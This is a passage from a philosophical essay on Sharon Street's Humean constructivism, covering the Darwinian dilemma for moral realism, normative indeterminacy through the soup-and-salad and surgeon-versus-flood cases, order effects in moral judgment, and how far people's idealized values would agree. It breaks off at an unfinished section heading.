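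Given Igor's outlook, he seems to have a reason to issue the challenge, but it is hard to derive that reason from Street's rules. Igor values his honour, so he has a reason to take any *necessary* means to preserving it. But a duel isn't strictly necessary, because he could humiliate the man in some ingenious way or persuade his neighbours that honour is really about respect for the law. Walden adds that Street counts a judgment about reasons as correct unless the person's other judgments show it to be mistaken. Street's theory therefore implies that both "Igor has a reason to issue a challenge" and its denial are correct.

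Walden's solution is to include what social scientists call a schema, a set of shared concepts and habits that people absorb from their society. Igor's schema makes some options obvious and keeps others from seriously occurring to him. Walden compares this with grammar, which shapes how people speak but doesn't supply what they say. Among the options that Igor's schema leaves open, a challenge really is the only way to keep his honour. Having a human body affects practical reasoning in a similar way. When Igor wants a sip of tea, he doesn't consider teleporting it into his mouth and reject the idea as impractical.

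These features could give many people reasons in common, but only people with similar bodies or upbringings. A Caligula from another planet might share neither. Schemas can also give people different reasons, since someone from a culture without duels would have no such reason to issue a challenge.

It is also unclear whether a schema should survive idealization. Laura's idealized standpoint reflected something about the tuna that had never occurred to her. If Igor's reflected every alternative to a duel, his reason to fight might disappear. Walden could reply that Igor would then be a different kind of agent. But if the schema stays fixed, idealization may preserve some of the blind spots it was supposed to correct.

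### Attachment and loss

Street has since explored her own argument from what all agents have in common. In *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss* (2016), she asks whether people can live in full awareness that they will lose everyone and everything they love without becoming anxious, depressed or numb. She suggests that every agent necessarily faces this problem, although its details depend on what each agent is attached to. After discussing Korsgaard, she sketches a different way for constructivists to defend the objectivity of ethics, partly inspired by Buddhism. She speculates that the best solution to the problem may be the same for everyone and may involve taking up an ethical perspective on the world.

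This softens her earlier view. In 2012, she defined Humean constructivism partly by its scepticism about arguments that derive moral values from agency as such, and here she is trying to develop such an argument. If it worked, ethical conclusions would follow from every possible standpoint, and her view would no longer be Humean. But she hasn't withdrawn the earlier arguments. She says the overall view is too much to defend in one paper, and she presents the universal solution only as a possibility.

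An argument of this kind works only if every agent has the problem and there is one best solution. Most of the eccentrics do seem to have the problem, since lawns die and so do Caligula's victims. But the creature that values only its own death has nothing it is afraid to lose. And agents who do have the problem could respond in different ways. Caligula, for example, might learn to accept that every victim dies and go on torturing calmly.

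Street's later talks try to connect the solution with concern for others. In the abstract of a talk at Northwestern University (2018), she describes a "standpoint of pure awareness", which she explains in terms of the kind of attention people cultivate in meditation. She plans to argue that this standpoint solves the common problem, is an ethical perspective, and involves accurately seeing a lack of difference between oneself and others.

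*Street Explains the Difference Between “Me” and “Not Me”*, an article in the college newspaper The Bates Student, reports on a later talk about a hiker called Victoria who has broken her leg. Karyn wants to help her, Serena walks away, and Sadie is amused and wants to make the pain worse. Street compares Sadie with a shopper imagined by the philosopher John Perry. The shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for whoever is making the mess, until he realizes that the sugar is coming from his own cart. He stops looking and cleans it up. Street suggests that Sadie could similarly discover that she is located in Victoria just as much as in Sadie, because the same awareness is present in both.

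If this is right, Sadie resembles Beth with her bowl of chili. She already cares about her own pain, but she is wrong about whose pain Victoria's is. Correcting that mistake would give her a reason to help without requiring any new basic value. The argument is ingenious, but it depends on a disputed claim about what a self is. Street illustrates the claim with a drawing that people can see as either a young woman or an old one. Neither way of seeing it is a mistake, so if the comparison holds, Sadie's ordinary view of herself may not be a mistake either. The argument also requires Sadie to mind her own pain. A Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible, including his own, could accept everything Street says about the self and still want the same thing.

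### Whether truth would be enough

Realists can say that agony is bad and that Caligula is wrong about it, however coherent he is, without having to find a commitment that every agent already has. But he could be wrong forever, because the existence of an independent truth does not imply that everyone who is consistent and informed will find it.

Realists can't secure agreement by including truths about value among the facts that idealized agents are given, just as constructivists can't secure it by building in impartiality. A realist who expects agreement has to show that ordinary facts and good reasoning would lead people to the truth about value wherever they start. Parfit hoped for something close to this, claiming in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-normative facts, had considered the arguments carefully, and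 were free from distorting influences. Street's Darwinian dilemma raises the question of which influences count as distorting.

### The Darwinian dilemma

Street begins with the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Hardly anybody makes the opposite judgments, for example that someone's kindness is a reason to hurt them, though they are easy to state. A creature that made them would probably leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also protect their offspring and tend to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

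Street thinks that selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that something calls for a response, and that these tendencies later influenced what people judged on reflection. She does not claim that people inherit opinions. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might often feel called upon to kill other males' cubs, and females might not hold it against them. People's considered values would then probably be very different too. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and says that her argument depends on their being roughly right.

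Realists have to say how natural selection's influence on people's values is related to the independent truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, then natural selection has pushed people's values around without regard to the truth, like wind and tides pushing a boat that could reach its owner's destination, Bermuda, only by luck. There are so many possible sets of values that Street thinks realists who take this option should conclude that most of their value judgments are probably mistaken.

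An obvious objection is that people can correct for the influence of natural selection by reflecting on their values. They have done so for thousands of years, and many have rejected some of their natural tendencies, such as treating outsiders worse. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal. But people can only test a value judgment against the facts and their other value judgments. If natural selection distorted all these judgments, she says, then the ones people use to correct the others are distorted too.

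If reflection always works from values a person already has, then Caligula and someone who starts from opposed values can both reason perfectly and still end up with very different values. Independent truths about value would not lead them to agree unless something in their starting points already made them responsive to those truths.

Realists can instead say there is a relation, because selection favoured ancestors who could recognize the truth about value. Parfit suggested that humans evolved to respond to reasons much as giraffes evolved long necks. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. She compares it with her adaptive link account, on which judgments about reasons helped our ancestors simply by getting them to do useful things. On this view, the judgment that one should help someone who has helped them works a little like the reflex that pulls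 a hand away from a hot surface.

She gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account.

- It is simpler, because it does not mention independent truths about value.
- It is clearer how it works. A predator can eat an animal that fails to notice it, but nobody can fall over an irreducible truth about value, so it is hard to see why noticing one would help.
- It explains more. It can account for people's tendency to favour their own group, which many now think is unjustified and which the tracking account can't explain as a perception of the truth. It can also say why nobody thinks that purple things are a reason to scream: such a judgment would have been useless.

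Some realists think that facts about value are natural facts, which could more easily have affected survival. Street replies that these realists still need to know which natural facts are facts about value, and that they rely on their existing values to work this out. If selection shaped those values, she can ask again whether it led them towards the truth.

Street uses an imagined hospital patient to argue that pain is not an exception. The patient takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation of his broken leg. He still has good reason to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it seems implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. Replying that the sensation is no longer pain would not help realists, for the same reason that Sobel's definition of agony suits Street.

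Antirealists can accept the whole evolutionary story. On Street's view, selection helped give people the values they started with, and what is valuable for each of them depends on what those values imply. So it is no coincidence that people think broken bones are bad for them and are right. She adds that the argument does not depend on evolution. Any good causal explanation that accounted for enough of people's values without appealing to independent truths would create the same problem for realists.

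### How much the dilemma shows

At most, the dilemma shows that realists should doubt nearly everything they believe about value. It does not directly show that realism is false. Street thinks this scepticism is too implausible to accept, but Guardo points out that an unattractive conclusion may still be true. There could be facts about what matters that nobody will ever know.

Realists have also questioned Street's case against tracking. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to tracking fail, so realists can still say people evolved to recognize moral facts. Others try to do without tracking. T. M. Scanlon thinks each domain has its own standards of truth, so truths about reasons don't have to cause anything. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), this avoids Street's version of the dilemma but runs into another one.

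Street faces a version of the same question if her own theory depends on normative assumptions, as Greif argues.

The dilemma does more damage to the hope for agreement than to realism itself. Even if a tracking account succeeded, it would show only that our human ancestors survived by recognizing certain truths. It would not apply to a Caligula with a different ancestry. Realists could expect him to agree with them only if his history had also led him to the truth, or if he could reason his way to it from values that conflict with it.

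### The moral lottery

Street later explicitly compared realists to the eccentrics. She asks realists to imagine all the coherent systems of values an agent might have ended up with. Realists think that at most a few of these are correct. Caligula, the grass-counter and the hand-clasper each find their own system obvious, and so do realists. When Street asks realists why they think they hold a correct system, they can only repeat that torture is clearly bad. She compares them to someone who insists she has won the New York Lottery, although her only evidence is that she bought a ticket. If there are independent truths about value, Street concludes, realists are probably as "hopeless at recognizing" them as the eccentrics are.

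Parfit thought this demand was impossible to meet, because nobody can show that evolution led people to true beliefs about value without assuming that some such beliefs are true. Similarly, nobody can show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is, but that is not evidence that the clock is wrong.

Chappell goes further and rejects the lottery odds. In a lottery, people know that a chance process selects the winner and gives each ticket the same probability, but no such process decided whether pain is good or bad. Chappell thinks it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad in itself than good in itself, and he sees nothing incoherent in starting from that view. If Street says that he *should* treat the possibilities as equally likely, he replies that she is relying on a norm of belief that holds regardless of what anyone accepts, which is the kind of thing she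 denies.

Chappell accepts that realists must think they have been lucky, but he distinguishes two kinds of luck. If someone guesses the time correctly, the luck undermines her belief. If she was lucky to have parents who taught her to read a clock, rather than growing up in a cult that taught her nonsense, she can still trust the clock. Chappell thinks people who recognize that pain is bad are lucky in the second way, because their minds fit the truth about value and they might easily have had minds that didn't.

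He seems right about the lottery. We can think many coherent systems of value are possible without thinking them equally likely, just as we can with histories of Rome. Hopster (2019) likewise argues that the force of Street's challenge depends on which judgments we think people could have held. Arriving at the truth looks like an astonishing coincidence if we count every logically possible judgment, but the coincidence may be much smaller if we count only those that beings like us could have come to believe. Hopster concludes that the challenge can succeed against particular versions of realism but not against realism in general.

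Chappell's claim that Street must rely on an independent norm is less convincing, because Street can argue from the realist's own norms. Most realists think that people should lose confidence in their beliefs when they learn that something unrelated to the truth produced them. Street can, without accepting any independent norm herself, ask why realists make an exception for beliefs about value. Chappell needs to explain what makes a mind fit the truth about value, beyond saying that such minds get the right answers.

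Even if Chappell can explain this, his reply will not persuade Caligula. Caligula can start out as confident that other people's pain is good as Chappell is that pain is bad, and both can be consistent and know all the ordinary facts. Chappell grants that if there are many such coherent systems, where people end up depends on where they start. He can call Caligula irrational, since he thinks there are independent truths about what it is rational to believe. But Caligula will reject those truths too, and no further fact or correction of his logic will make him accept them.

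### One conclusion for every standpoint

Street at one point claimed that all standpoints share one conclusion, constructivism itself. Guardo explains that she wanted this because she treats constructivism as a judgment about reasons, and on her theory such judgments are true only relative to somebody's standpoint. A realist could therefore say that constructivism may be true from her standpoint but is false from his. Street answers that the Darwinian dilemma works from every standpoint, so anyone who thinks it through has conclusive reason to become a constructivist.

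Guardo argues that Street can't claim this while also being a constructivist about reasons for belief, as she is. The dilemma relies on norms of belief, such as preferring simpler and clearer scientific explanations, and accepting what one's premises make very likely. Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually follows the second norm but makes an exception for conclusions that would leave her severely depressed. Scepticism about value would do that to her, so she has no reason to draw the sceptical conclusion. Shannon is peculiar, but she still has beliefs, and the dilemma fails from her standpoint.

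Guardo thinks Street can give up the claim, because actual realists accept the norms she uses. He also offers her a better answer to the realist. Constructivism need not be true only relative to a standpoint, because it is a theory of what makes judgments about reasons true, not a theory of what anyone should do.

Even if everyone accepted constructivism, that would not unite their values. Caligula could agree with everything in Street's papers and conclude that he has excellent reason to torture.

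To show that Caligula would change, Kantians need a value that anyone who values anything must hold. It must concern other people as well as the agent, and it must be able to outweigh whatever else the agent cares about. Otherwise Caligula might admit that his prisoners matter a little and torture them anyway. Realists need to show that agents with opposed values could all reach the truth about value using only ordinary facts and standards of reasoning they already accept. They also need to show that an agent who reached the truth would come to care about it. Sadie might conclude that Victoria's pain is bad but not be moved by it, and keep walking up the trail.

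## Whether each person has a single idealized standpoint

Caligula's idealized standpoint is easy to identify, because the philosophers who invented him gave him one overriding aim and no other values that conflict with it. Anna and Ben have many values, and some of them do conflict. Asking whether the two would agree after correction assumes that there is a fact about what each would then value. A person's values and the facts might not determine this. They might leave some questions unanswered, allow several incompatible answers, or lead to an answer that the person would disown.

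### Soup and salad

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, an article in the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, describes someone at a café who can order soup or salad but not both. She judges that, all things considered, she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. She holds both judgments at once and can see that they conflict.

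Street thinks that, strictly speaking, a traveller can't judge that she must get to Rome while denying that she has any reason to take the only plane, and a customer can't judge both that she ought to order the soup and that she ought to order the salad instead. So neither of the customer's apparent judgments is genuine. But in Street's theory reasons come only from genuine judgments, so the customer seems to have no reason to order either dish, even though she knows that both are tasty, filling and cheap. It is more natural to say that she has some reason to order each, and that she is wrong to think she ought to order one rather than the other. Ranking her judgments by depth doesn't help, because she holds both weakly and nothing else in her life depends on them.

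Perhaps she has made some further judgment without noticing, since anyone who judges that she ought to have the soup presumably also judges that she has some reason to have it. According to the article, however, only a genuine judgment can commit her to another, and she hasn't made a genuine judgment about either dish.

She has made one about lunch, though. She judges that she ought to eat something, and nothing conflicts with that. Street's rule about means and ends gives her a reason to take any *necessary* means to eating, but neither dish is necessary, since the other would do. To give her a reason for each dish, the rule would have to cover sufficient means too:

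> If a person ought to pursue an end and an act would be enough to achieve it, she has a reason to do that act.

This brings back Broome's example of someone who could stop feeling hungry by killing herself. Even a very weak reason to do so creates a special problem for Street, because most people judge very firmly that they have no such reason. If the rule implies that they have even a slight one, it overrides one of their deepest judgments.

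Street could make an exception for acts that the person judges she has no reason to do. The article objects that Street would then have to make the same exception for necessary means. Suppose a traveller doesn't know that she can reach Rome only by plane, and judges that she has no reason to board one. The exception would remove her reason to go to Rome simply because she didn't know how to get there.

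But Street seems to have a good reason to treat the two rules differently. If someone sees no reason to take the *only* means to an end, it is doubtful that she really has the end. Rejecting one of several available means raises no such doubt. A person can seriously want to relieve her hunger and see no reason at all to kill herself, because she could eat instead. Street would still have to show that valuing an end commits people to seeing some reason for every means they haven't ruled out, which is less obvious than what she says about Rome.

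Her original rule already gives the customer a reason to have the soup or the salad, since having one or the other is a necessary means to having lunch at this café. The article considers adding a principle that anyone who ought to do one of two things has some reason to do each. It rejects the addition because someone who judged that she ought to have lunch or kill herself, to be rid of her hunger, would then have a reason to kill herself. Without the addition, the customer is in much the same position as the traveller in Schwartz and Velasco's example, who ought to drive or take the bus but neither in particular. The customer has a reason not to leave the café hungry but, oddly, the taste of the soup still gives her no reason to order it.

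Street might accept this result and argue that it is less strange than it looks, as she does with the ideally coherent eccentrics. One of these eccentrics is an imagined anorexic who values being thin above everything else, knows all the facts and has no deeper value that counts against starving. Street suggests that after talking with her at length to make sure of this, we might tell her to "go for it". The article points out that the customer, unlike the eccentric, is confused. The customer needs help making up her mind, and telling her to skip lunch would not help her do that.

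According to the article, Street can't dismiss the example just because conflicts this stark may never occur, since she herself says that a theory of value "must prove itself in its handling of hypothetical cases".

Conflicts among three or more judgments are common, and Street's ranking doesn't clearly settle them either. Berker notes in the Harvard University handout that Street would need further rules for them. Suppose Ben judges that he ought to spend his whole ten thousand dollars on his mother's care, that he ought to give half of it to the charity, and that he ought to lend half of it to a friend. His mother's care matters to him more than either the charity or the friend, but perhaps not more than the two together. His mother gets the money if judgments compete one against one, but she may not if shallower judgments can add up. Neither rule favours any particular values, yet they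 give Ben different idealized standpoints.

### Two ways to become coherent

In more serious conflicts, a person may have several ways to become coherent. Suppose Clara holds two principles with equal strength, and they are equally central to her other views. One is never to kill an innocent person. The other is always to choose whatever leads to the fewest deaths. She has never had to choose between them. Then she considers two cases:

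- A surgeon can save five dying patients only by killing a healthy visitor and using his organs.
- A flood is heading for five people in a valley. An engineer can save them only by opening a gate, which will send the water into another valley and drown a farmer.

If Clara thinks about the surgeon first, she is appalled. She keeps the ban on killing and limits her other principle, which now requires choosing the fewest deaths only among options that don't involve killing an innocent person. This fits well with many of her other beliefs about medicine and war, so the ban becomes more central to her views. When she gets to the flood, she feels that the engineer ought to open the gate. But this reaction now conflicts with one of her deepest judgments, so she gives it up.

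If she starts with the flood, it seems obvious to her that the engineer shouldn't let five people drown to avoid killing one. She keeps the principle about the fewest deaths and accepts that people may sometimes kill the innocent. She then revises her views about medicine and war to match. By the time she considers the surgeon, her horror conflicts with nearly all her other views, so she concludes that if the facts are as described, he ought to kill the visitor.

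Clara knows the same facts and is consistent at both endpoints. She can't determine which is correct by ranking her principles by depth, because they started out equally deep and whichever one she kept then became the deeper one. If anything, the ranking makes the effect of her starting point permanent.

A properly idealized Clara would plausibly consider both cases together, so the order wouldn't matter. But she would still have two equally deep principles and a strong reaction in favour of each. She might accommodate both reactions with the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to kill someone as a means to saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The surgeon kills the visitor as a means and the engineer kills the farmer as a side effect, so Clara could condemn the surgeon and approve of the engineer. She would then have revised both principles and reached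 a third endpoint. Whether it is better than the others depends on how much she should care about keeping her principles simple, compared with keeping her reactions to cases, and her values may not settle that either.

Street could also object that her theory concerns what follows from Clara's standpoint as it is now, not a process. Logical consequences don't depend on the order in which anyone notices them, so this reply does remove the effect of order. But Clara's present standpoint contains two equally deep principles that conflict in these cases. She is therefore in the same position as the customer in the café, and the theory gives no verdict about the surgeon or the engineer. To get one, Street would have to say how Clara should resolve the conflict, and there are several ways to resolve it.

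### Whether order affects experts

Clara is imaginary, but order also affects real people's judgments about cases like hers, even when those people have studied such cases for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with other people and found that the order of the cases influenced both groups' judgments about equally. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

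The same two researchers then tried to find conditions that would shrink the effect. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated how morally good or bad it would be to save five people from a runaway boxcar. In the Switch case, the rescuer diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, the rescuer pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path.

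The share of participants who gave the two acts the same rating was 24 percent when Switch came first and 45 percent when Push came first, mainly because people judged Switch more harshly after reading a case like Push, while their judgments of Push changed much less. The researchers found no evidence that the effect was smaller among philosophers, or among those who said they were experts on these problems or already had stable opinions about them. They also told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about different versions of each case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much.

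This is far from showing that anyone has several idealized standpoints. Even the participants who had to reflect typically spent less than two minutes on each case, and the effect might disappear over months of serious thought. The effect on philosophers' principles, which is closer to what happens to Clara, did not appear in the second study, where 59 percent of the philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first and 62 percent did after reading it second.

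The experiments make it harder to assume that expertise and careful thought will remove the influence of the order in which people consider cases. An idealized Clara would know about this influence and could try to discount it by not favouring a principle just because she chose it in the first case, but she would still not know which principle to keep.

### Choosing how to idealize

Part of Clara's problem is deciding whether to consider her cases one at a time or together, and how much weight to give a simple principle. Anna faces similar choices. She could learn about malaria from statistics or from a week on the ward, and she could think about the money alone or argue about it with Ben. Suppose she spends a week on the ward and another with her brother, who is working nights to stay in college. If she goes to the ward first, his troubles may seem small, but if she visits him first, she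 may come to the ward already determined to help him, and feel sorry for the patients without changing her plan. In either order, she would have both experiences and learn only true things from them.

In most subjects, people can choose a method by checking how often it gives the right answer. David Enoch, in "Why Idealize?" (2005), uses the example of telling the time. It makes sense to trust someone with a good view of an accurate clock, because the time doesn't depend on what anyone thinks it is, and that person is likely to get it right. If a view makes idealized attitudes the source of truths about value, its defenders can't justify their procedure this way, because there is no independent answer for it to get right.

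We may not be able to idealize Anna simply by giving her all the information. David Sobel, who proposed the transfer principle, argued in the 1990s that no one could fully appreciate from the inside all the lives they might lead. Someone who had lived many different lives could no longer experience a sheltered life as a person who had known no other would. A being that could hold all this in mind would be very unlike Anna, and it is not obvious why its preferences should settle what she has reason to do.

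Street avoids some of these problems because she doesn't have to predict what Anna would come to want. If Anna's present values already determine how much a stranger's child matters compared with her brother's degree, the order of her visits makes no difference to her reasons. If they don't, something else has to determine it, such as the first judgment she would reach, the simplest one, or the one she would keep after a calm discussion. These may differ. Like the rule for Ben's three judgments, each needs a justification, and it is hard to see where one could come from except somebody's values.

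### Letting the person's own standards decide

An antirealist will naturally want those values to be Anna's. If she trusts quiet mornings more than late arguments, perhaps her idealized standpoint is the one she would reach by thinking on quiet mornings. This seems better than imposing a method on her, and it will often be enough, because people have views about when they think well. Most distrust decisions they made when drunk or furious.

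Yet Anna may be as uncertain about methods of reflection as she is about the money. She may think that calm helps her to be fair but also makes her forget what poverty is like. Even a settled view about methods would be only one of her values, and it is unclear why it should have authority over the rest. Suppose she learns that enough quiet mornings would lead her to stop caring about her brother. She could conclude that she never had much reason to care about him, or just as well that quiet mornings are bad for her judgment.

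Some people also endorse methods that protect their mistakes. A man might read only books that his pastor has approved. If his own standards determine his idealized standpoint, it may contain every error that his pastor wants him to keep. Most people would say that he would choose a better method if he knew more, but then someone has to say how this better-informed version of him learned more and how he weighed what he learned.

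Requiring the person to approve of the method *afterwards* doesn't help, because a procedure that can change a person's values can usually also change their opinion of the procedure. People who come out of a sect's month-long retreat, for example, often think it opened their eyes.

### Disowning the result

Before the retreat, the same people might have been horrified to learn what they would come to believe. This is a different problem from having no idealized standpoint or having several, because they could reject the result even if the retreat produced the same definite one every time.

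Their horror doesn't by itself show that the result is wrong for them. On Street's theory, people can dislike what their own values imply, as Laura might when she finds out about the tuna, and still be mistaken to reject it.

The surgeon's case is different. Suppose Clara has not yet settled her views, and a friend tells her that if she thinks about the flood first, she will end up approving of the surgeon who kills his visitor. Clara says she would never want to become someone who thought that. Her values don't already imply this conclusion, because they lead to it only by one route, which they don't require her to take. So her horror is not a mistake, and she can treat it as evidence about what she values and take the other route because of it.

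### Accepting gaps or making a choice

Clara could instead avoid choosing a route by counting as her idealized values only those she would hold at the end of every acceptable route. At all three of her endpoints, she thinks that the engineer should save the five people if he can do so without harming anybody, and that the surgeon must not kill a visitor when it would save no one. She would have idealized views on these and many other matters, but not on the original two cases. Likewise, the customer would definitely have a reason to eat something.

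I think this is the most accurate description of many people. If their values leave some questions open, a theory of reasons can reasonably leave them open too. But Clara still has to decide which routes are acceptable. Ruling out lies and contradictions is not enough, since a clever recruiter for a sect could change her values by telling her only carefully selected truths. If she excludes too few routes, hardly any of her values will survive all of them, but if she excludes every route that leads somewhere she dislikes, she is just protecting her current values. The questions left open will also tend to be the ones on which she most wants guidance, because those are where her deepest values conflict.

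Jean-Paul Sartre thought that in such cases people have to make a choice that nothing settles for them. In a 1945 lecture, he described a student who had come to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to join the Free French forces in England and avenge his brother, whom the Germans had killed. But he also wanted to stay with his mother, who lived only for him. Sartre told him that he was free and should choose. He added that the student could not have escaped the choice by asking for advice, because people usually know roughly what a given adviser will say. Similarly, if Clara knows where each route of reflection leads, then in choosing a route she is also choosing her values.

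Street could accept this. Once the student has committed himself to his mother, that commitment gives him reasons. But if his earlier values were balanced, he had no idealized standpoint that favoured staying, and he would have made no mistake by leaving. A friend who correctly predicted that he would stay would know something about his psychology, but wouldn't have discovered that he had more reason to stay than to go.

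If Anna and Ben are like this, each has a range of possible idealized standpoints. Anna's values may leave open how much her brother's needs should count against a stranger's, and Ben's may leave open how far he can favour his own family. Whether they agree about the ten thousand dollars might then depend on how they resolve these questions, and they could disagree without either having made a mistake.

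## How far different people's idealized values would agree

Anna and Ben may each have a range of idealized standpoints, but that leaves open how far apart the two ranges are. They might overlap almost completely or have very little in common. The argument for expecting a real difference has three premises:

1. What a person has reason to do follows from that person's own evaluative standpoint together with the facts.
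2. Making a standpoint coherent and informed does not add any basic values that everyone must share.
3. Actual people's basic values, or the weights they give them, differ in important ways, and becoming coherent and informed would leave those differences in place.

If all three are true, actual people would have importantly different idealized values, which is the human divergence claim.

The first premise is Street's own view. A realist who rejects it can still think that Anna and Ben would hold different values after correction, but will add that at least one of them is mistaken. If the premise is true, neither has to be mistaken, so a difference in their idealized values is also a difference in what they have reason to do.

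The second premise denies what Korsgaard and other Kantians hope to show. Caligula and the grass-counter support it, since each is coherent and informed but lacks values that most people consider basic. But they don't support the third premise, because they show only that coherence and information allow a huge variety of values, not how much variety there is among human beings.

So the possibility claim does not establish the human divergence claim. The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which comes close to stating the conclusion by itself. That premise is about actual people, so we cannot settle it by imagining possible agents.

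### Judgments that hold from many standpoints

Agreement is a matter of degree. Hopster calls a judgment standpoint-invariant to the extent that it follows from different evaluative standpoints. He proposes that antirealists should understand moral objectivity this way, so that a judgment is more objective the more varied the standpoints it follows from, regardless of how many people hold them. A judgment that follows from the standpoints of a million members of one sect could be less objective than one that a monk, a banker and a herder would all reach.

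Hopster illustrates the idea with Louis, a conservationist who thinks that no human being has reason to order bluefin tuna. On Hopster's account, Louis is claiming that this judgment follows from another person Laura's standpoint as well as his own, whether or not she has noticed. He can try to show her this by giving her facts about the species or getting her to imagine its loss. But if nothing she values counts against ordering the fish, he is wrong about her, and his judgment is less objective than he thought, even though it is true of him and many other people.

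Hopster doesn't say how to measure the variety of a set of standpoints, so his account can't be used to score judgments. He also accepts that some possible agents won't share even the most widely held judgments. This doesn't undermine the human divergence claim, which concerns only human standpoints.

A bigger difficulty is that two standpoints can support the same judgment for opposite reasons. The coherent Caligula would judge that he ought to pay for doctors because he wants his victims to live longer, and a kind emperor would judge the same because he wants his subjects to be well. But they would disagree about what to do with the patients once they recovered. A long list of shared judgments can thus exaggerate how similar people's values are, especially if it covers only the circumstances they have met so far.

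### What human beings have in common

Aubé Beaudoin (2019), in *Le constructivisme humien et les raisons des autres*, illustrates an objection from Berker with the case of Albert, who sees a child drowning in a river. Albert's neighbour, whom he hardly knows, is close enough to save the child without any risk. Most people would say that Albert can tell straight away that his neighbour has a reason to do it. But if the neighbour's reasons depend on the neighbour's values, Albert apparently has to learn about those values first.

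Constructivists can reply that human beings are similar enough for Albert to be fairly confident. Street suggests this in her 2010 paper, where she says the similarities between people's reasons may be many and deep. She adds that these similarities depend on people happening to have similar values and circumstances, and therefore on a shared human nature, if there is one.

There are good reasons to think this. Hopster points out that all humans share most of their evolutionary history and therefore many needs and preferences. They also share social practices, institutions and a growing stock of knowledge. Idealization would greatly extend this shared knowledge, since Anna and Ben would both have all the relevant facts.

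Much of this agreement goes unnoticed because nobody needs to mention it. Hopster's examples are that we have reason not to put a hand in a fire and not to eat something that smells of faeces. The judgments humans actually make vary very little compared with all those someone could conceivably make, such as that plants are more valuable than people.

But how small the variation looks depends on the comparison. Anna and Ben agree about fire, but they disagree about how much a brother's education matters compared with the lives of strangers. Comparing them with people who worship plants makes their values look similar, but it doesn't make that disagreement any easier to resolve.

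Berker thinks persistent moral disagreement makes it hard to believe that people share enough values. Aubé Beaudoin replies that constructivists can borrow realists' explanations of disagreement. People often have different factual beliefs, and self-interest distorts their thinking. He takes an example from Enoch. If Peter Singer is right about what the rich owe the poor, most well-off people ought to give away nearly everything they own, so they have a strong motive to find fault with Singer's arguments. People also make mistakes in working out what their values imply.

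To show how easily this could happen, Aubé Beaudoin imagines agents with only one value, respect for human life. Each has to decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. He thinks they would find this hard and probably wouldn't all give the same answer. If respect for life does imply one answer, the agents who got it wrong would change their minds after idealization. If it doesn't, their shared value leaves the question open, and they may still disagree after idealization. So actual disagreement is only weak evidence that idealized values would diverge.

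### Reasons for all social beings

Julia Driver defends a substantive Humean constructivism in "Contingency and Constructivism" (2017). She thinks all social beings have certain reasons, which would be another source of agreement. Bagnoli quotes her suggestion that people, as social beings, treat another person's well-being as "at least some reason to act", which Driver thinks may be a kind of psychological necessity. People also need a general point of view to discuss morality, and this would correct for their tendency to feel more for those close to them.

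A psychological necessity for human beings would not apply to a Caligula from another planet, but it would create some overlap between Anna's values and Ben's. But agreeing that there is "some reason" to value a stranger's life settles very little. Anna already accepts that a stranger's life counts for something, since she admires the stranger who paid for her mother's surgery. She and Ben disagree about how much it counts.

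The corrected perspective would narrow that disagreement if Anna had to make her choices from it, but Driver's argument seems to show only that she needs it to talk to other people. She can agree with Ben, from a general point of view, that her brother is no more important than anyone else's, and still think that she in particular has more reason to pay her brother's fees. A constructivist also can't build the corrected perspective into the idealization, because the idealization's conditions have to stay formal.

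### Values with a shared history

Evolution and sympathy can't explain all the agreement in people's values. The principle that every human being has equal dignity became widely accepted only recently, and human psychology cannot have evolved much in that time. In *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, Maclure (2020) therefore adds history to Humean constructivism. He thinks people establish values together over time, especially by voicing disagreement and making demands for justice. On this view, values are a little like money or soccer tournaments, which exist because people accept them but which no individual can abolish. The principle of equal dignity still applies to a man who refuses to treat others as his equals, and other people will blame him for violating it.

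Maclure emphasizes how robust such norms can be. Forceful and widespread criticism can change them, but he finds it hard to imagine people giving up the principle of equal dignity unless somebody forces them to. One of his examples of who might do so is a caste that has enhanced itself with gene editing and artificial intelligence, taken power and granted itself the privileges of the old nobility.

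This plausibly explains why Anna and Ben, who may have grown up with the same laws and arguments, agree about so much. It also implies that people from societies with different histories will probably agree about less. And a norm can be secure in a society without following from the values of everyone who lives there. For example, a landlord might obey the laws against discrimination only to avoid fines. His neighbours may rightly say that his prejudice violates a norm they all live under, but on Street's theory that doesn't settle whether anything in his own standpoint condemns it.

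Sankaran suggests another way a community could produce agreement. He thinks the community's practice of deliberation determines what a person's judgments commit them to. If so, neither Anna nor Ben can decide alone what fairness requires, and two people who value it are committed to much the same things. This would reduce disagreement about what shared values imply, but it wouldn't determine how much fairness matters compared with loyalty to a brother.

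Maclure's example of assisted dying shows how people who start from the same norms can still disagree. He begins with the widely accepted judgments that competent patients may refuse life-saving treatment and that doctors may sedate dying patients continuously to relieve their pain. These judgments seem to favour allowing assisted dying. But an opponent of assisted dying who had accepted both could make her views coherent by giving up her approval of continuous sedation. Maclure says that his account of where values come from does not resolve moral disagreements. He relies on coherence for that, but coherence does not always determine which judgment to give up.

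### An illustration with twenty questions

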